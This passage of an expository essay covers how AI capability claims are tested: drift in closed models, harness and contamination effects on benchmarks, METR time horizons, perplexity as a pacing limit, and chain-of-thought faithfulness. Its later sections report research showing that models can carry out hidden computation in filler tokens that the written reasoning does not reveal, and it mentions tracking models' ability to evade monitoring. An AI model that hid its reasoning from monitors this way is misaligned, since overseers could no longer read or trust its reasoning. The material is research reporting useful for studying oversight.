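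A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the combined test, as the March version did. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut, but one of its reported mistakes is consistent with it. GPT-4 wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, when 4,323 is 3 × 1,441.

The instruction to think step by step mattered. In March GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters in reply to each prime-number question, and in June it wrote about four. Without the instruction, the two versions were much closer in accuracy, at 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June.

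In another task in the revised paper, Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers there were in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Because the correct count varies, the March version could hardly have scored so well by giving a default answer. Yet without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored only 27.0%, compared with 32.0% for the June version. The June version seems to have done badly mainly because it had stopped writing out its work. The study doesn't show whether a different prompt would have made it start again.

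Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model has a capability if it can do a task under some prompt, even if a particular prompt fails to bring this out. They also argued that models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, the first stage, and that later training mostly affects which ones appear. That second claim is now dated, because later training can also greatly improve performance on hard problems, as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did in mathematics. But the distinction between having a capability and showing it still holds, so a low score establishes only that a system failed under the conditions of the test. A researcher who wants to say that it can't do the task has to try other conditions.

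### A fall from 80 to 60

Suppose that a service answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in March and 60 of 100 in June. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.063$$

or about 6.3 percentage points. The observed fall of 20 points is more than three times as large. If the service's true accuracy had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this big only about once in 500 comparisons. The true fall probably lies somewhere between 8 and 32 points, and the researcher can be confident that the service changed.

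The calculation does not indicate the cause. The company may have installed new weights, edited the hidden instructions, sent some requests to a different model or changed the sampling settings. When users complained in April 2026, for example, that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problem to three product changes and said the programming interface was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the model's weights had not changed either, and that one of the three changes involved the reasoning-effort setting. An outsider who had tested only Claude Code might well have reported that the model itself had declined.

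Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the possible causes of a drop in performance. If they had given the same questions to Claude Code and to the model through the API, a drop in Claude Code's score alone would have pointed to the product rather than the model.

Arithmetic can also show whether a known fault is large enough to explain a drop in accuracy. In August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Even if every misdirected request had failed, a service with 80% accuracy would have fallen only to about 67%, so a fall to 60% would need a further explanation. But an outsider could do this calculation only after Anthropic had published the 16% figure.

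Frequent testing can at least show when a model changed. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) gave the leading models about 100 everyday tasks once a day. In a trial run in late July, they saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days, and on July 29 OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. They say only that the two may be linked. With so few tasks, chance alone can move a daily score by several points, which may also be why the top three models kept swapping places in August.

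### Other systems that scientists cannot open

Closed models are also a problem for scientists who use them as instruments. If a psychologist has a closed model sort thousands of diary entries by mood, nobody can repeat the sorting once the company retires the model, even with the same diaries and prompt. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) warn that language models are rapidly changing psychology's methods. They recommend prioritising open models and standardising how researchers report their use of language models. Two of them also worked on *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026).

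One can fairly object that science has never depended on opening up what it studies. Astronomers can't open a star, and psychologists learned a great deal about human memory before anyone could observe much brain activity. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) make a related complaint about double standards in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. Before language models, social scientists paid people to label texts. Two trained people with the same instructions would disagree about some texts, and one person would probably disagree with their own labels a year later.

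Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also criticise an earlier study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, in which language models varied more from month to month than human workers did. They argue that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, when a fair comparison would have used several pools. The study's one locally installed open-weight model varied less than the humans. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose counting a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even when individual outputs differ.

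Unlike a star, a closed model can be replaced without notice between two observations, but change alone doesn't make a subject unscientific. Influenza viruses change every year, so virologists keep dated samples that they can test again. Economists cannot rerun the crisis of 2008, so they date their claims and look for patterns that recur in many countries. Researchers who study language models can do both. They can store copies of open-weight models for retesting, and they can date their claims and look for failures that recur across models. A failure that appears in ten models from four companies doesn't disappear when one company updates its product.

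Stars and viruses are still imperfect comparisons, because neither has an owner who can read a published paper and correct the weakness it describes. Online platforms are a closer comparison. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* describes how ecologists use data from search engines and social media, whose hidden algorithms and changing policies can bias the results. It also mentions wildlife trackers that report an animal's processed location but withhold the raw data. Ecologists can still learn from such sources, but they have to consider whether a sudden change in the data came from the animals or from the company. So the objection defeats the claim that closed models can't be meaningfully studied, but researchers still have to detect when a model has been replaced.

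### How to make a result last

Testing a dated version of a model removes the most obvious source of change. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months in 2025. The 6,930 answers had an average score of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no long-term drift. This is some evidence that results from a dated version can remain comparable for months.

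But the scores also rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variation in the series. These cycles moved the score by 0.14 from lowest to highest point. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computation when their servers are busy, for example by using a compressed version of the model, but their experiment couldn't test this. In a statement quoted by InfoQ (2025), Anthropic's engineers wrote that they never lower the quality of their models because of heavy demand, busy hours or overloaded servers.

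The cycles may not be typical, since the study used one problem and one model. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days and found its average performance fairly stable. Still, anyone who repeats a test should spread the runs over different hours and days, because results from a single afternoon may not show how the system behaves at other times. Spreading them out also shows how much the score normally varies, which helps in judging whether a later fall is unusual. Repetition can't fix a bad test, though. The June version of GPT-4 was extremely consistent in calling almost every prime number composite.

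An open-weight model can serve as a control. In the March and June example, the researcher could also have given the 100 questions to a downloaded model, using the same hardware and scoring program both times. If the downloaded model's score stays level while the service's score falls from 80 to 60, the questions and scoring are probably not the cause. If both scores fall, the researcher should check the scoring program before blaming the company. The control can't show why the service changed, but other laboratories can still rerun the downloaded model after the company withdraws the closed one.

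Researchers should also publish every raw response. Nobody outside OpenAI can now query either of the GPT-3.5 versions that Chen and colleagues tested. But the team released all its prompts and responses, so anyone can still count GPT-4's March 2023 mistakes by last digit to check whether it was relying only on that digit.

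## How are claims about what a model can do tested?

A claim that a model can do something becomes testable once someone has chosen a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, which together are called a benchmark. The score also depends on the harness (the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions), how much computation the tester allows and how many attempts the model gets. Two careful testers can therefore publish very different scores for the same model.

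In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, also reported a score of 62.7% for Astra, and all three numbers are correct.

### How the harness changed a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to win. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched the test.

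ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The score compares a model's number of actions with this baseline, so a model that completes a level with more actions gets only partial credit. People who failed a level don't count towards its baseline, which makes the standard fairly demanding. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

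Sol's 7.8% came from ARC Prize's own harness, which is deliberately plain so that every company's model works under the same conditions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous". Three weeks after ARC Prize listed the score, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed it to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

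François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the change in principle. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its standard harness lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. Its "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish were as follows:

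| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
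| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the standard harness, changing only the effort setting moves the score by 45 points, but more effort doesn't always help, since Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. The highest setting cost the least with both harnesses, perhaps because a model that understands a game finishes it sooner. The well-known 99.9% is the best of 12 results, although any of the adapter scores would have led to the same conclusion.

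The two scores in OpenAI's announcement differ by 92 points, but they come from different harnesses. A footnote in the announcement discloses Astra's settings. The closest like-for-like comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain of 55 points in two months.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. But it does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to win with the standard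 harness, where Astra still lost a third of the points.

### How many attempts?

A model usually solves more problems when it is allowed four attempts at each instead of one. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

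These pairs contain more information than either number alone. If every task were equally hard for Sol and its attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in four would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.559)^4 \approx 0.96$$

so Sol should have solved about 96% of the tasks. It solved only 68.7%, which means that its failures were concentrated in tasks it could hardly ever do. For those tasks, repeated attempts are of little use. A single success rate of 55.9% could equally describe a model that has about an even chance on everything, and a customer would have good reason to treat the two models differently.

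Whether it is fair to give a model several attempts depends on the claim being tested. A programmer with a reliable test can let the model try four times and keep the version that passes, but a patient who receives four different diagnoses has no such test, so the relevant figure there is the model's success rate on a single attempt.

### Who ran the test?

Developers know how to get the best from their own models, but they also decide which results to publish. Independent testers have less reason to flatter a product, and they can put competing models through the same procedure. The following table compares Sol and Astra on both kinds of test:

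| Test | Who produced the score | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1.1, a blend of many tests | Artificial Analysis | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC Prize | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | OpenAI | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, work at a computer's command line | OpenAI | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench, professional tasks | OpenAI | 18.1% | 41.4% |
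| LifeSciBench, life sciences | OpenAI | 59.9% | 60.3% |

OpenAI introduced Astra as the smartest model in the world. On the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, Astra scored only 0.3 points higher than its predecessor and lower than three Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.7. To its credit, OpenAI included these figures in its announcement. They are consistent with Astra's larger gains elsewhere, because an average over many tests dilutes a big improvement on a few of them. But a reader who saw only the ARC-AGI-3 result would greatly overestimate how much better Astra is at everything else.

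The ARC-AGI-3 episode also shows that an outside tester can underestimate a model. OpenAI was right about the harness, and the foundation could check the effect for itself because the settings are available to everyone. An independent test with a common harness is usually the best evidence for comparing companies. An outside test that uses the developer's recommended settings, as ARC Prize now does, is better for finding out how well a product can perform.

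Independent testing is also limited, because outside researchers need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations that measure AI capabilities, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, according to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page. Anyone can test a model after its release, but by then news outlets have already reported the developer's numbers.

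### Contaminated questions and faulty grading

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a real open-source project and a description of a problem with it. The model changes the code, and software then runs tests the model has not seen. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by paying programmers to screen the tasks. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

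The first fault is contamination. The projects are public and their history includes the fix a human programmer wrote, so a model can learn the fix from its training data. The second fault is in the grading. A test might call a new function by a name that the original programmer chose but the task description never mentions. A model that writes a working function under another name then fails.

Contamination and bad grading make each other worse, even though contamination raises scores and bad grading lowers them. Suppose 10 tasks in 100 have tests that accept only the original fix. An excellent programmer who has never seen the fixes will score at most about 90, while a model that remembers them can score 100. Near the top of the scale, a higher score then measures exposure to the answers more than skill.

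Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions. According to Understanding AI, a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, which left little room for the test to measure further improvement.

Testers can write new questions to check for contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it and Sol scored 78.5%. Because the older flaws may have appeared in training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

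Memory may explain only part of the drop, because the new flaws could also be harder to exploit. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving both sets of flaws to human experts, or to a model trained before any of the flaws became public. The fresh test supports the narrower conclusion that Astra is much better than Sol at exploiting flaws that neither is likely to have seen. Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had known about, so it could not have memorized them.

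### Time horizons

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. METR uses a more intuitive scale, how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

METR first has people do the tasks. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study, it paid them extra for speed or success, and it took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow worker. METR then gives the same tasks to the models, with no time limit, and fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

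$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the task's length for humans, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Take a model with *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 0.7:

| Task length for a human | log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* | Predicted success |
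|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 33% |
| 4 hours | −2 | 20% |

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person an hour, though the model may need only a few minutes. It doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for an hour. An employer who wants 80% reliability would need to limit this model to tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

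In the original study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly two hours for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. The later task set described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. If those estimates were twice the true times, the measured horizon of a model in that range would be almost double its real horizon.

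The method also becomes unreliable when a model succeeds at nearly everything. Suppose a model solves 90% of eight-hour tasks, the longest in the set. Its horizon would be about 70 hours with *β* = 0.7 but about 24 hours with *β* = 1.4, and the set has no harder tasks to show which is right. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of Astra without written reasoning, in which scores were so close to the maximum that the horizon could be anywhere between 8 minutes and an hour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics tasks.

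### When does a score support "can reason"?

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An English vocabulary test, for example, doesn't measure the intelligence of someone who speaks only Korean. The same problem affects time horizons. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's longer tasks also require far more specialist knowledge, since the short ones include simple web searches and the long ones include machine-learning work. If a model improved because it had learned more about machine learning, METR's curve would show this as a longer horizon. METR itself found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

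Michaelov and colleagues classify research on the general capabilities behind a model's behaviour as interpretability rather than evaluation, so they would apply their stricter conditions to a claim such as "Astra can reason". This makes sense if "reason" means a process inside the network. But people often use the word for something they could observe, such as reliably solving unfamiliar problems that take several steps. Tests can support the claim in that sense, even for a closed model, although it takes more than one high score.

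The problems have to be new to the model, and the model should still succeed when they are changed superficially. Other tests of the same ability should also give similar results, but scores on two benchmarks from the same foundation differ sharply. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a DeepSeek model from October 2026 at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Some of the gap may come from the harness. Even so, anyone who had inferred from the puzzle scores that these models could reason through unfamiliar situations would have predicted much higher scores on the games.

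Astra meets more of these conditions. It did well on unpublished games, using fewer actions than most players who succeeded, and scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. This supports the claim that Astra can learn the rules of new, deterministic games at least as efficiently as people, provided it can keep its earlier reasoning. The claim needs that condition because the score dropped to 62.7% with the standard harness. The drop doesn't show that Astra can't reason, since people also do worse at long puzzles if someone keeps taking away their notes.

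Testers can learn more by examining how a model earned its score. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored below 1%. They also found that Astra wrote notes in its own compact code, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which lists changes to coloured mechanisms in a game. ARC Prize describes these notes as a symbolic model of the game. They are good evidence that Astra had identified the mechanisms, because with the standard harness it had to rely on its notes later. But the near-perfect scores came from runs with the adapter, where Astra also used hidden reasoning that ARC Prize could not read.

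### Perplexity as a yardstick

Since benchmarks wear out, OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that needs no set of questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their progress and as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, the model gives each actual token *x<sub>i</sub>* some probability, based on the tokens before it. The loss *L* and the perplexity are

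$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^L$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, the product of the probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

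In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2 if the loss uses natural logarithms. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. But he also writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. We may be able to use perplexity to tell that a model is stronger, but not what it can do.

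Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but he had three objections to basing a limit on it.

The most important problem with using pretraining loss to measure capability is that it misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports two examples from Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares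 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds the same pattern in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart.

Ivanov quantifies this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

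Kaplan also objects that developers could easily manipulate the measure by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly whenever a Z came up, which would raise its perplexity.

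Kaplan's remaining objection is that under a limit, companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

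Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both models predict the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second 4. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit.

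Lower perplexity is better, but it doesn't guarantee more correct answers. For example, two models might answer the same two yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 both times, so it gets both questions right and has a perplexity of 1.67. The second gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45, so it gets the second question wrong, yet its perplexity is only 1.50. Such cases matter less over large amounts of varied text, and in practice models with lower perplexity have been more capable, but perplexity can't replace a test of the ability in question.

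Outsiders would also have to take the numbers on trust. They can't calculate the loss of a closed base model because they can't run it or see its probabilities. Anthropic's capability index is just as hard to check because it relies mostly on internal benchmarks. It is a modified version of Epoch AI's public index, but *Epoch AI* warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### A proof that anyone can check

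On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has a real part of 1/2. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both this version and a 76,000-line one.

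People can accept the result without reading all 17 million lines, because Lean's small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. A person still has to confirm that the final theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes no extra axioms, but this is far less work than reading the whole proof.

As with the unit distance proof, checking the result requires no information about the model. The theorem would be true even if the training data were contaminated and Claude had memorised the whole argument from a forgotten manuscript.

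The Lean file is much weaker evidence about Claude. It records only the finished argument, so it doesn't show how the model found the proof or how much Alpöge contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Alpöge as describing guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that the human guidance mattered most early on. Anthropic could test this by giving the problem to the same version of Claude many times, with and without Alpöge's early suggestions. That version would have to be one trained before the proof became public.

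Those runs would also give a success rate, which a single proof can't provide. To estimate how often Claude solves open problems in general, researchers would have to choose a list of problems in advance and report every failure. Mathematicians can accept a low rate because Lean rejects invalid proofs, so one success in a thousand attempts would have given them the theorem.

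## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

No one can tell just by reading a chain of thought whether it records how the model reached its answer. It reads like such a record because it contains false starts and changes of direction, which a finished proof leaves out. To test it, researchers remove the text, alter part of it or add something to the prompt, and then measure the effect on the answer.

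These experiments answer different questions, which people arguing about reasoning models often run together:

| Question | Intervention | Result that would support "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does producing the text help? | Make the model answer at once | Accuracy falls |
| Does the content of the text affect the answer? | Alter a step, or swap in text from another problem | The answer changes |
| Does the text describe the computation? | Plant something in the prompt that changes the answer, or examine the network's internal states | The text mentions the planted influence, or matches the internal states |

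A model asked for two numbers that multiply to 21 may find 3 and 7 more often after writing 200 tokens simply because it has run 200 more forward passes. Or its answer may depend on a line it wrote, such as "3 × 7 = 21", while the text omits that an example in the prompt had already suggested the pair.

### Does producing the text help?

On hard questions, a model's written reasoning usually does show how it reached its answer. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped the open-weight model Qwen3-14B at set points in its reasoning and made it choose an answer. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% with a limit of 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048 and 76.6% with 8,192.

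Those scores don't show whether the steps themselves helped or only the extra computation did. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, separated the two by replacing the steps with dots. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters, far smaller than any leading commercial model, on lists of three-digit codes. The task was to decide whether a list contains three codes whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The codes 052, 751 and 307 pass, because the digits in each position add up to 10.

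The model reached 100% accuracy on lists of 12 codes when a row of dots separated the question from the answer. Without the dots, models trained for five times as many steps got 66%, which is close to guessing.

The dots help because the task splits into small sums that don't depend on one another. At each dot the network can add a different pair of codes, and at the end it can check for a third code that cancels one of the pairs. The dots look the same, but the network computes different numbers at each one, and later positions can use those numbers through attention.

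The model learned to do this only because half of its training examples spelled out the pair sums. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, gained nothing from dots on standard tests. The study showed that this kind of hidden computation was possible, but not that any product used it.

Two years later, *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found the effect in much larger models that had no special training for it. The models included DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, open-weight models that people can also use through an API. Adding filler such as dots or a counting sequence raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Some gains were much smaller, and another large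 model, Qwen 3 480B, barely benefited. The paper also cites Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed product, from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts.

Because DeepSeek V3's weights are public, Brauer and colleagues could also examine its internal states. For a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, they found both numbers in those states at the filler positions, where the written output showed only filler. The total also appeared just before the answer when the model answered correctly, but when it answered wrongly, only the two numbers were present. An automated procedure recovered the hidden values in 82% to 94% of cases across both models and four kinds of task.

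### Problems that need written steps

Dots can't replace every chain of thought. Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and a model has to work out their final order from a list of the shuffles. Each shuffle rearranges the order left by the previous one, so a natural solution is to work through them in sequence.

Pfau and colleagues explain the theory behind this. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that a certain kind of circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that following the cups through an arbitrarily long list is not in this class. Adding dots doesn't remove this limit, because every dot goes through the same fixed number of layers. A written note such as "order now 3, 1, 5, 2, 4" can remove it, because the model can continue from the note on the next pass.

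So if a model solves a long enough problem of this kind, intermediate results must have passed through its text. That is a good reason to expect chains of thought to contain real information about hard problems. But the theory concerns problems that keep getting longer, and a model with many layers may be able to follow a dozen shuffles without writing anything. The theory also requires only that the tokens carry the intermediate results, so a model could in principle write them in a form no person would understand.

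### Does the content affect the answer?

Kambhampati's group tested the value of correct steps by training models on wrong ones. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, where a program can check every line of the reasoning. They trained small models from scratch, with about 380 million parameters each, and none of these was a product. Some models learned from 500,000 mazes together with the correct paths and the steps by which A\*, a standard search algorithm, had found them. A\* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

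$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g*(*n*) is the number of steps from the start to cell *n*, and *h*(*n*) is the distance from *n* to the goal in rows and columns, ignoring walls. A cell four steps from the start, with the goal three columns and two rows away, gets 4 + 5 = 9.

For other models, the researchers swapped the search records at random between mazes. Each correct path then came after the record of a search through a completely different maze. The table gives the share of test mazes that the models solved:

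| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Cave-like | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid search record, yet they usually did at least as well as the others. A model trained on paths alone solved only 10.0% of the loop-free mazes. The records must therefore help in some way other than teaching a correct search method. They may have provided extra room for computation, as the dots did.

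In this experiment, the researchers changed the training data and trained separate models. Quanta Magazine described this as replacing a model's correct traces, which could suggest that they changed the text while a model was using it. Because the models were trained separately, the experiment can't show that a model trained on correct records ignores what it writes. When such a model solved a loop-free maze, its whole record was valid 97.7% of the time, under a check that a single error would fail. In a separate test with longer problems, that share fell to 51.8%.

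Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used didn't reliably make the records more valid. In the model trained on correct records of mazes with randomly placed walls, solution accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corresponding loop-free model, that share stayed at 97% to 98%. In a follow-up, Kambhampati and colleagues further trained existing Llama and Qwen models to answer questions. Training on incorrect steps with correct answers worked better than training on correct steps.

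The content of the written reasoning does appear to affect the answer. When Carlon and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning at answer time with reasoning from another question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Random tokens reduced accuracy less. If the text only provided room for computation, reasoning about the wrong question should have worked as well as the original, and no worse than random tokens. Some of the original text's benefit may come from copying, because a chain of thought can already contain the answer when the researchers stop it.

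### Which steps matter?

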